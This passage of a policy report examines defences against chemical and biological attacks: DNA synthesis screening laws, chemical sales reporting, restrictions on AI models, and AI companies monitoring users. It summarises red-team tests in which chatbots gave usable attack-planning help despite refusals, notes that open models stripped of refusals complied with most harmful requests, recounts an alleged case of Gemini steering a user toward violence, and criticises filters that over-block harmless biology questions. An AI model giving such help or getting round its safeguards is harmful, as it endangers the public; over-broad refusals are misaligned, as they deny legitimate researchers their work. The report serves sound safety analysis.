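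That is a dreadful result, but it is hard to say exactly what failed. A company may have had no screening, its software may have missed the match, or an employee may have seen the match and decided the customer was trustworthy. A count of parcels does not distinguish between these failures, although only the first two would certainly have let Martin through as well. The test also measured whether suppliers would send fragments, and having fragments is still a long way from having a working virus.

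IFP says that several unpublished studies involving industry and government also found current screening inadequate against determined actors, though it acknowledges that the methods of such tests have been hotly debated. Its own staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) mentions a similar case from 2006, when someone bought a piece of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier without adequate vetting.

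Screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, but AI protein-design models can produce proteins that may do the same job with a rather different sequence. In a Microsoft-led paper published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 toxins and other proteins of concern, and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs were good at recognising the original proteins but much less consistent with the redesigned ones, and some missed many of them.

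Before publishing, the researchers told the software makers and government officials, and worked with the makers on a fix. The updated programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants most likely to work according to computer predictions. Nobody made any of the proteins in a laboratory, so it is unknown how many of the remaining 3% would have been harmful. An attacker wouldn't know either, and finding out would take laboratory skill that most plotters have lacked. A non-profit holds the paper's sensitive data and releases it only to approved researchers.

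The repair is encouraging because it was made quickly and without waiting for an attack. But it has to be repeated as design models improve, and it helps only at companies that use the updated software. The 36 parcels are more worrying than the 3%. IFP sensibly points out that AI-designed sequences attract attention because they are an interesting technical problem, but an attacker doesn't need them if he can buy the ordinary sequence from a company that doesn't screen.

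### What the law requires in late 2026

Screening has been voluntary for most of the past two decades. The American health department issued guidance in 2010, and large suppliers agreed on a common procedure through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Gammack, whose industry has asked Congress to regulate it, calls this "largely an honor system". Companies that screen pay for staff, delay some orders and lose some revenue, and they may lose customers to competitors that don't screen.

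The United States first tied funding to screening in April 2024, when a framework from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy required anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes its two planned stages. Suppliers would screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) from April 2025, then lower the threshold to 50 and look for a wider range of harmful sequences from October 2026. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

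The replacement took 18 months. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026 as a national policy known as NSTM-6. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nuclear and biological security non-profit, gives the policy's main terms. Recipients of federal life-science money must buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST will also run adversarial tests on both the software and the suppliers. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns that they cannot resolve.

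An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy phases in and does not take full effect until October 2027, so its requirements do not describe how suppliers behave now. NIST's duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University, whom 王 quotes, welcomes the move from voluntary screening to verification but doubts that NIST has the money to do so much so quickly.

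The larger gap is that the policy binds people through federal grants, so it doesn't reach companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals who have none. By one estimate, about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that sell to both federally funded and other customers may find it simpler to screen everybody, but NSTM-6 doesn't require them to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start screening.

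Closing that gap needs legislation. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) in January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House also has a bill, H.R. 10197. Neither is law, and NTI is urging Congress to merge them and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. An open letter in June asked for mandatory screening and recordkeeping, according to the biotechnology news outlet GEN. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for protein design.

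| Place | Measure | Status in November 2026 | Whom it binds, or would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6 | Issued, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science money, and suppliers who want their custom |
| United States | S. 3741 | Bill | Gene synthesis companies |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Proposal of December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
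| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary | Nobody |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Stalled over unrelated provisions on genetic modification | Private suppliers |
| China | No national screening policy | Some large suppliers screen through the consortium | Nobody |

The European proposal is the broadest of these. Mehta and Hopkins report that member states would have to audit suppliers according to risk, and that fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. According to IFP, Britain has named mandatory screening a priority, but British guidance still has no comparable enforcement. More than 50 countries have export controls that require some screening, but a supplier faces a penalty only if regulators find it has sent dangerous sequences abroad without a licence. These controls don't cover a domestic order from someone like Martin.

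### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. No outside company sees what the user makes with it, so the checks on orders no longer apply unless somebody builds them into the machine.

The 2024 framework covered sales of these machines. A check at the point of sale can stop Martin from buying one, but it cannot prevent misuse by a legitimate owner or a later second-hand buyer. NSTM-6 therefore requires the machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. It allows offline use only within limits that NIST must verify.

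Gronvall objects that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, while many older ones are already in laboratories. It encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer a trade-in but doesn't require it. The danger from existing machines is probably modest for now, because long, accurate DNA is still difficult to make without sophisticated chemistry and quality control, though it may become easier. IFP says that nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines, which is strange because they could undo most of the effort that goes into screening commercial orders.

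### Chemicals are harder to judge from an order

Chemical sellers have no equivalent of the sequence check used for DNA orders. A hairdresser, a farmer and a bomb-maker may all buy the same chemical, so the seller has to judge whether an order is suspicious from the quantity, the concentration and the customer.

The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bans members of the public from buying the most dangerous chemicals that can be turned into explosives above set concentrations, although a country may license some purchases. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions involving these chemicals, or a longer list of ordinary products, to a national contact point within 24 hours. A transaction may be suspicious if, for example, the customer cannot say what the product is for.

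The regulation covers bomb-making materials but not poisons. Chemical weapons come chiefly under the Chemical Weapons Convention, through which governments control listed toxic chemicals and their precursors. Britain's Poisons Act requires members of the public to have a licence for certain poisons and explosives precursors, and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions. None of these rules required anyone to report the castor beans in Southport. Many toxic industrial chemicals are also too widely used for a general ban.

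In 2006 Congress created the main American programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), to protect the places where chemicals are stored. About 3,200 high-risk sites had to secure their stocks against theft and sabotage, and government inspectors checked that they did. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend CFATS, but one senator's objection blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. Inspectors could then no longer enter a site without the owner's consent or require any security.

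The lapse also ended checks of employees' names against the terrorist watchlist. By the government's count, these had found more than ten people with possible terrorist ties over the life of the programme. Congress did not restore CFATS in the following two years, and it appears still to be defunct. Sites can ask for free advice under ChemLock, a voluntary scheme. Since 2023 the federal government has also asked retailers to report suspicious purchases of bomb ingredients, but unlike European retailers, they are not legally required to do so.

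Sellers' reports have exposed bomb plots. In February 2011 a chemical supplier in North Carolina told the FBI about an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Texas. The freight company due to receive the parcel for him also became suspicious and called the police. Investigators found bomb-making plans and a list of possible targets, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. This is one of the clearest examples of a purchase revealing someone the authorities were not looking for. But Aldawsari had already bought his other main ingredients without raising any alarm.

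In 2015, staff at a hardware store near Frankfurt, Germany, reported a couple who had bought an unusual amount of hydrogen peroxide and given a false name. Police found a pipe bomb in their home. The husband went to prison for weapons and explosives offences, but the court found insufficient proof that he had planned a terrorist attack.

A report helps only if somebody follows it up. Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011, had bought a small quantity of a chemical from a Polish supplier. An international customs operation picked up the purchase, and the Norwegian security service received his name on a short list in December 2010, but it took no action before the attack. As with Southport, nobody had both the time and the duty to investigate further.

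These cases involve explosives, and nobody knows how many suspicious purchases went unreported, so we cannot calculate a success rate from them. But they show that ordinary employees with no access to intelligence can notice an unknown attacker. Staff at the DNA companies have an easier task because they can see what a sequence is.

### Suppliers that do not screen

Attackers can buy from whichever supplier has the weakest screening. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) notes that many companies, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, are under no mandate to screen. A single careless supplier might therefore make everyone else's screening pointless.

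That is too pessimistic, but how much depends on what the attacker knows and what happens after a refusal. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, and screening catches 90% of dangerous orders. (Both figures are close to IFP's targets for 2030, and nobody has measured rates this high.) An attacker who picks a supplier at random then has a 28% chance of getting his order (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). If refusals have no consequences and he tries up to three suppliers, his chance rises to about 63%. If the first refusal leads the police to him, it stays at 28%. If he knows which suppliers don't screen, it is close to 100%.

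Reporting suspicious buyers therefore matters at least as much as refusing them, and so does keeping attackers unsure whether they will be caught. IFP compares screening to a hidden tracking device for cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities where the device became available, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which. The comparison is limited because a car thief steals repeatedly and can switch to another crime when the risk rises, while a person who wants to cause a pandemic needs to succeed only once and may not care about prison afterwards.

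IFP also warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen, since attackers would then know which ones to avoid. But under NSTM-6, researchers who must buy from certified suppliers need to know which ones those are. This conflict would largely disappear if the law required every supplier in a country to screen, which is a better argument for the bills in Congress than concern about fairness between companies.

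Large markets can also influence suppliers in other countries. Mehta and Hopkins report that American buyers account for 30 to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so a foreign supplier that wants their business has a reason to screen. IFP spoke to a German company that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Suppliers that never sell to such customers do not have this incentive.

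### Laboratories for hire and trusted insiders

An attacker without skill might pay someone else to do the work. Contract research companies carry out experiments for clients, and "cloud laboratories" let customers send instructions over the internet to automated equipment. A DNA supplier that checks only the contract laboratory will see a respectable business with good reason to order genes, even if the laboratory's client is the attacker. Supply-chain checks, one of the practices that Carter and colleagues list, are meant to deal with this, but they work only if the laboratory knows its clients and passes the information on.

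No DNA screening law or policy described here requires every contract laboratory to check its clients and their experiments. Many probably do so anyway, since they have to understand a project to price it and carry it out. Contract laboratories are a promising place for a check because their scientists see the whole experiment, while the DNA company sees only one ingredient. Automation weakens that protection if a machine carries out the steps and no scientist reviews the experiment as a whole.

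Attackers with a professional reason to buy dangerous materials are harder to stop, because customer screening is meant to filter out people without one. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters, would have passed any customer check because working with anthrax was his job. The Rajneeshees, who got their salmonella from a commercial medical supplier, might also have passed, because they had a licensed laboratory with a plausible use for it.

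American law requires an FBI background check for anyone with access to the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and laboratories must keep inventories of them. Neither control is much use if researchers treat the rules as an obstacle. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, a commentary on American border checks, lists legitimate scientists who evade transport rules to save time as one of the main threats. They mean no harm, but their shortcuts make it harder to spot someone who does. The commentary also notes that unlicensed laboratories have operated in the United States until somebody found them by accident, and nobody runs background checks on the staff of a laboratory that regulators don't know about.

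### Agents that nobody has to order

Most past plotters chose chemicals or toxins such as ricin, and would not have needed to order synthetic DNA. Anthrax occurs in soil and infected livestock, salmonella in food, and chlorine in many factories. If a government judged DNA synthesis screening by how many recorded plots it would have stopped, it would rate screening very low.

Some of the most dangerous viruses can't be collected from nature. Smallpox has been eradicated, and the only declared stocks are in two guarded laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. The 1918 influenza virus had disappeared in its original form until scientists reconstructed it in 2005. An attacker outside the few laboratories that hold these viruses would have to steal one or build it, and building it requires obtaining DNA. Pathogens that still circulate can be sampled from nature, but finding a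 dangerous strain, keeping it alive and growing it all take skill. Modifying it to make it more harmful would usually require synthetic DNA too.

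## What do restrictions on models prevent?

An attacker who has a dangerous pathogen, or the DNA to build one, still needs laboratory skills that most past plotters lacked. Restrictions on AI models aim to keep those skills scarce by stopping models from teaching, troubleshooting or planning for people who intend harm. They can prevent only the harm that the model would have added, so an imperfect filter on a very helpful model may prevent far more than a perfect filter on a model that wouldn't have improved anyone's chance of success.

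### What each restriction asks of an attacker

Before training a model, developers can remove hazardous material from the text it will learn from. The researcher David Manheim would leave out the microbiology of infectious diseases altogether, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. An attacker using such a model would have to find the missing knowledge elsewhere and judge whether it was correct. Manheim accepts that the model would also be less useful for some legitimate research, but suspects the trade-off is worthwhile.

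Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves the knowledge in it. An attacker has to either draw out an answer the model has learned to withhold, which takes persistence or skill, or use a model that refuses less. Filters add a second obstacle, and a company can improve them without retraining the model. A filter can also redirect a question instead of ending the conversation. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hands many biology questions to an older, weaker model.

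Tiered access sets a model's limits according to who is using it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes two versions with identical weights. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to the general public and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser limits, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. To get the looser version, an attacker has to pass as a legitimate scientist, take over a scientist's account or already be a scientist.

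If a developer withholds the weights, an attacker has to steal them to get a copy. Google DeepMind has raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Filters and tiered access depend on this security because they run on the developer's computers and are not included in a stolen copy.

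| Restriction | What an attacker has to do | Does it still work if the weights get out? | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous data removed | Learn the missing material elsewhere | Yes, unless somebody trains the material back in | Everyone loses that knowledge, including vaccine researchers |
| Refusal training | Draw out an answer, or find a model that refuses less | Only until somebody removes it | Some harmless questions go unanswered |
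| Filters | Get past a second check | No | Some harmless questions go unanswered |
| Tiered access | Pass a check on his identity and work | No | Paperwork, and exclusion for people who cannot prove who they are |
| Withheld weights | Steal a copy, or wait for an equally good open-weight model | No | Nobody outside the company can adapt the model or run it privately |

### What beginners gained in the laboratory

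The best evidence of how much help from models there is to restrict comes from the laboratory trial with 153 people, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent four hours a day in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus as a stand-in.

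The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but nobody taught them the techniques. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

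The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate benefit, and its result therefore does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with completion rates as low as those observed would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference.

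The results for individual tasks look a little better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

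Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could moderately hinder beginners, make no difference or help them substantially. They also chose this analysis after the trial, once low completion rates had made the planned comparisons uninformative. It deserves less weight than a planned result, though it agrees with the pattern in the smaller steps.

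The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial was run with the companies' safety filters switched off, so it estimates the help that a perfect filter could take away. If AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success by *u*, a restriction that removes all of this help prevents a share of attacks equal to 1 − 1/*u*. That share is about 30% at the trial's central estimate of *u*, 1.42, and 62% at the top of the interval, 2.62. If *u* is 1 or less, the restriction prevents nothing.

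In the earlier example of ten would-be attackers, AI help at the central estimate would raise the expected number of pandemics from 0.1 to 0.142, and a perfect restriction would bring it back to 0.1. This is only an illustration, because the trial left out a lot of what an attacker has to do. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, so they didn't have to set one up, buy materials without arousing suspicion or combine the separate tasks into one project. The calculation also excludes anyone who would attack only because AI had made it look feasible.

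### Why some expect much more help than that

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the idea that tacit knowledge protects the public. They argue that a model can put the important parts of a technical project into words, including what people usually regard as hands-on skill. They questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged the models' guidance accurate. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

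Their other main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemical syntheses for a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire practical skill without a teacher. But it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and it involved explosives rather than a living virus. He also did not need a language model, so his case is better evidence of what people can learn by themselves than of what AI adds.

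Both results can be right, because Brent and McKelvey assessed what models told people, while Hong and colleagues assessed what people then managed to do. A beginner may receive good instructions but fail to follow them, or may not know enough to ask for them. Hong's trial also gives Brent and McKelvey some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without tacit knowledge. The later tasks proved much harder than expected, so the need for tacit knowledge seems to hinder beginners at some stages of the work but not others.

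The trial's models are also out of date. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its new Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with making known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

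Anthropic reached similar conclusions about Mythos 5.1 in September. The model's system card defines CB-1 as the ability to give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon. To reach CB-2, a model would have to replace the rare experts whom Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons. OpenAI had described GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer.

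A company that assesses its own product has an interest in a result that lets it release the product. This makes the CB-2 finding less believable and the CB-1 finding more so, since the CB-1 finding is a reason for extra safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the CB-2 decision depends mostly on exercises in which people tried to use the model, and that these may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, one unusually skilled or unimaginative tester could change the result.

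Developers also set their own thresholds. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) proposes a way to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Its co-authors include Gary Ackerman, whose work on past CBRN plots appears earlier in this report.

When scientists showed the *New York Times* what chatbots had told them about biological weapons, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the information was already public, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). That defence is reasonable for an isolated fact, but it is weaker when a model gathers scattered facts, puts them in order and answers follow-up questions, because a person with a search engine might never manage that. A laboratory trial of 2026 models would best measure how much this adds, but none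 appears to have been published.

### How the safeguards held in tests

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published a test of 27 models. Its press release, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), says the testers sent almost 2,500 harmful requests based on real terrorist uses. Each was a single question in English, with no second attempt after a refusal.

The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. The testers judged that about a third of all answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. That is about three quarters of the answers that were not full refusals.

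Models refused around 80% of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. This suggests that developers have concentrated on the most recognisable dangers, even though crude chemical attacks are the most common kind of recorded CBRN plot. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond what the testers could find in public sources.

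Compliance with otherwise identical requests ranged from 17% to 42%, depending on the user's stated purpose. A model cannot verify that purpose, so a restriction that relies on it is weak. This is a good argument for tiered access, which checks users instead of trusting what they say.

These percentages do not describe the chatbots that most people use, because 23 of the 27 models tested were open-weight, and someone had already removed the safeguards from two of the 27. Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, ranked among the safest, but so did Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. An average is also a poor measure of protection against an attacker who can try several models, because he can use the one with the weakest safeguards, however good the others are.

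The American test covered four leading chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran it in the spring of 2026 without telling the companies, and published the results in November as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators tested two of the chatbots on planning a mass-casualty bombing and the other two on planning an attack on the electricity grid. None of the scenarios involved a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

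All four chatbots resisted to some extent by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. Investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing, and judged the resulting plans largely viable. Experts confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Kevin Walsh of the GAO took the results as evidence that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies".

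Walsh's conclusion seems right, but the test is weaker evidence that the chatbots would make an attack more likely to succeed. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. Some answers contained errors, such as inaccurate maps or an attack date when no event was scheduled. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic questioned whether AI had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit.

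The companies also said that their safeguards had improved since the test. OpenAI told reporters that the GAO had used an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026). OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the answers on GPT-6 Astra and said that the new model generally refused more of them, though no independent party has verified this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra resists attempts to get round its safeguards much better than its predecessor did, and applies stricter limits to users the company has flagged as high-risk.

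Newer models are not always safer. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models had, although safety instructions on the company's own website improved the results. Twelve hours is little time to someone who has been planning an attack for months. Safeguards that hold for less than that could still stop people who lose interest after an evening, but the GAO's test cannot measure how many would-be attackers would give up that soon.

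Neither test shows how well the strictest biology filters work. The GAO did not test them, and Tech Against Terrorism mostly tested models that don't have them. Hong's trial measured how much models helped with the filters off, and the GAO tested safeguards without measuring how much help they let through compared with what a search engine provides. Nobody appears to have measured how much a filter reduces a beginner's chance of success in a laboratory.

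That experiment would be awkward to design because such trials use harmless stand-ins, which a good filter should let people work on. If the filter blocked the stand-in task, the trial would mostly show that the filter was too broad. If the filter allowed it, the trial would not measure the filter's effect on an attacker. One compromise would be to apply the filter as though the harmless virus were a dangerous one.

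### When open-weight models catch up

A restriction on a closed model works only until somebody releases an equally capable open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. Even the longer lag Zhang cited is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law or build a vaccine factory.

Releasing a model's weights undoes most of the restrictions on it. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, the two models whose refusals had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests. Removing refusals can make a model less capable, and the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than most people have at home. But someone with the equipment could run a model without refusals as an online service, and its users would need only an account.

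The four-month lag is an average across many skills and may be different for biology. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, shortly before the release of its weights in July 2026. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step cyber-attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On biological troubleshooting, by contrast, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had almost matched the company's best closed model.

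Chatbot restrictions also do little to prevent misuse of biological design tools, the specialised models that predict how proteins fold or design new ones. Transformer reports that most are open-source and have no safeguards. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found no relation between how easily a tool can be misused and whether it is openly available, so developers don't seem to have been holding back the dangerous ones. Beginners have struggled to use the tools or understand their output, which has offered some protection, but this will weaken if AI agents learn to operate the tools and explain the results in plain language. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has recommended that developers give only verified users access to the riskier tools.

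Restrictions on closed models therefore mostly delay access, and even a short delay can be valuable. Suppose that one person a year tries to cause a pandemic, and that a new model would raise his chance of success from 1% to 5%. Delaying his access by four months, a third of a year, would prevent 1/3 × 0.04, or about 0.013 pandemics. If a pandemic killed ten million people, this would save about 130,000 lives on average. These numbers are invented for illustration, and the result is proportional to each of them. The benefit would also recur, because restrictions on each new closed model would apply for another few months before its abilities became freely available.

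Delay is worth more if somebody uses it to strengthen other defences, as the makers of DNA screening software did before Microsoft's researchers published the software's weaknesses. Larger repairs take longer. If the four-month lag applied to biology, an open-weight model as helpful as Mythos 5.1 would arrive around January 2027. The delay would cover only four of the 13 months between Mythos 5.1's release and October 2027, when the American policy on DNA screening takes full effect.

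Research is also slow by comparison. The participants in Hong's trial finished on 22 August 2025, and the results appeared almost six months later, on 18 February 2026. With open-weight models lagging by four months, ones as good as those in the trial could have been available before anyone outside the research team knew how much the models helped. Four months is long enough to fix software and run some quick tests, but a government that waits for a laboratory trial before deciding whether to act will probably decide too late.

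The delay could be longer if developers who publish weights also restricted their models before release. Removing hazardous training data is the most promising method, since its effect does not depend on a server or on the user's cooperation. But all the leading developers would have to do it, because an attacker would need only one capable model without the restriction. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test for terrorist misuse before release and governments to track the circulation of versions stripped of their restrictions, but it does not call for a ban on open-weight models.

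Restrictions that only delay access to a capable model may still stop some would-be attackers. Someone whose intent to kill lasts three months will have lost interest before a comparable open-weight model is released, and another person may never learn that it exists. The number of such attackers is unknown, and the most determined ones are surely not among them.

### The scientists who get refused

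Almost everyone who asks a model about viruses is a student, a doctor, a researcher or just curious. A filter that looks for dangerous subjects will therefore block mostly honest people, even if it is quite accurate. Mowshowitz complains that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent Fable 5's users to the weaker model. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards on Fable 5.1 but revised the cybersecurity filters. It says the revised filters wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but will still stop some harmless work because it chose a wide safety margin.

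Restrictions on models do little harm to most users. Someone who gets a worse answer to a homework question can look it up, which is much less serious than being contacted by the police because of a detection system's mistake. The restrictions do more harm to people who study dangerous pathogens in order to defend against them, because they ask many of the same questions as an attacker. The vaccines, drugs and disease detection they work on are the defences that remain if an attack is not prevented. A filter that delays their work could lead to deaths even if nobody attempts an attack.

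Better filters can reduce this conflict. OpenAI says that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Like its other claims about Astra, this comes from OpenAI's own tests. Such improvements probably have a limit, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can sometimes use the same words to ask how a virus infects cells.

Tiered access can exempt researchers from restrictions if they can prove what they do. A university virologist can ask her institution to vouch for her. Verification is likely to be harder for a student, a small company or a scientist in a country whose institutions the developer doesn't know. If those people turn to open-weight models instead, they may get the answers they need, but the developers of closed models can no longer see their questions.

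## What happens when AI companies watch their own users?

When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can check users' questions for signs that someone seems to be planning an attack. A chatbot is therefore a possible source of leads for the police as well as a tool to restrict. The leads could matter most for lone attackers, because informants and foreign intelligence services often miss them, and they may have typed into a chatbot plans they told no friend or relative about.

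### From a flag to a police visit

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles suspicious accounts. Suppose Martin, the fictional lone attacker, starts asking ChatGPT about growing viruses and about crowded places. Automated systems scan his messages using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), blocklists and other AI models. If they flag something, a trained reviewer reads the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns over time. Software is better at finding violent passages than at judging whether the writer is planning an attack or writing a novel.

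The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban Martin or pass the case on. If OpenAI bans him, it also bans any other accounts of his that it can find, and he can appeal the ban. Most enforcement involves only the company and the user. If the reviewer sees signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and assesses the risk against set criteria, with advice from mental health experts in difficult cases. It notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

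OpenAI also announced milder steps on 30 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several chats end this way.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a similar sequence for Claude. The company's investigators can also start a case from leads from public sources or "intelligence partners".

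After a referral, the police have to work out who the user is, since an account may show little more than an email address and a rough location. They then have to check their records, talk to people who know him and decide whether they have grounds for a search. They may know things that the company cannot see:

| Information about a suspect | The AI company | The police |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and stated plans | Everything typed into its own service | Nothing, until the company or a court order supplies it |
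| Real name and address | Sometimes, if he gave them truthfully | Can usually trace them, given time |
| Past violence and access to weapons | Only what he mentions | Criminal records, earlier visits, gun licences |
| Behaviour at home or school | Only what he mentions | Interviews with relatives and teachers |
| Use of other chatbots | Usually nothing | Whatever his phone and computer contain |

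A user's conversations with a chatbot may sometimes be the only warning of an attack. The New Republic recounts the case of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida with no links to extremists. His family's lawsuit alleges that Google's Gemini persuaded him he was at the centre of a conspiracy. In September 2025, according to the lawsuit, it sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy a truck and any witnesses. No truck came, and he later killed himself. Google described the conversations as part of a lengthy role-play. If the family's account is right, Google had the whole exchange, while there was no group for an informant to join and no odd purchase for a shop to report.

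### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then apparently shot herself. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the secondary school, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026).

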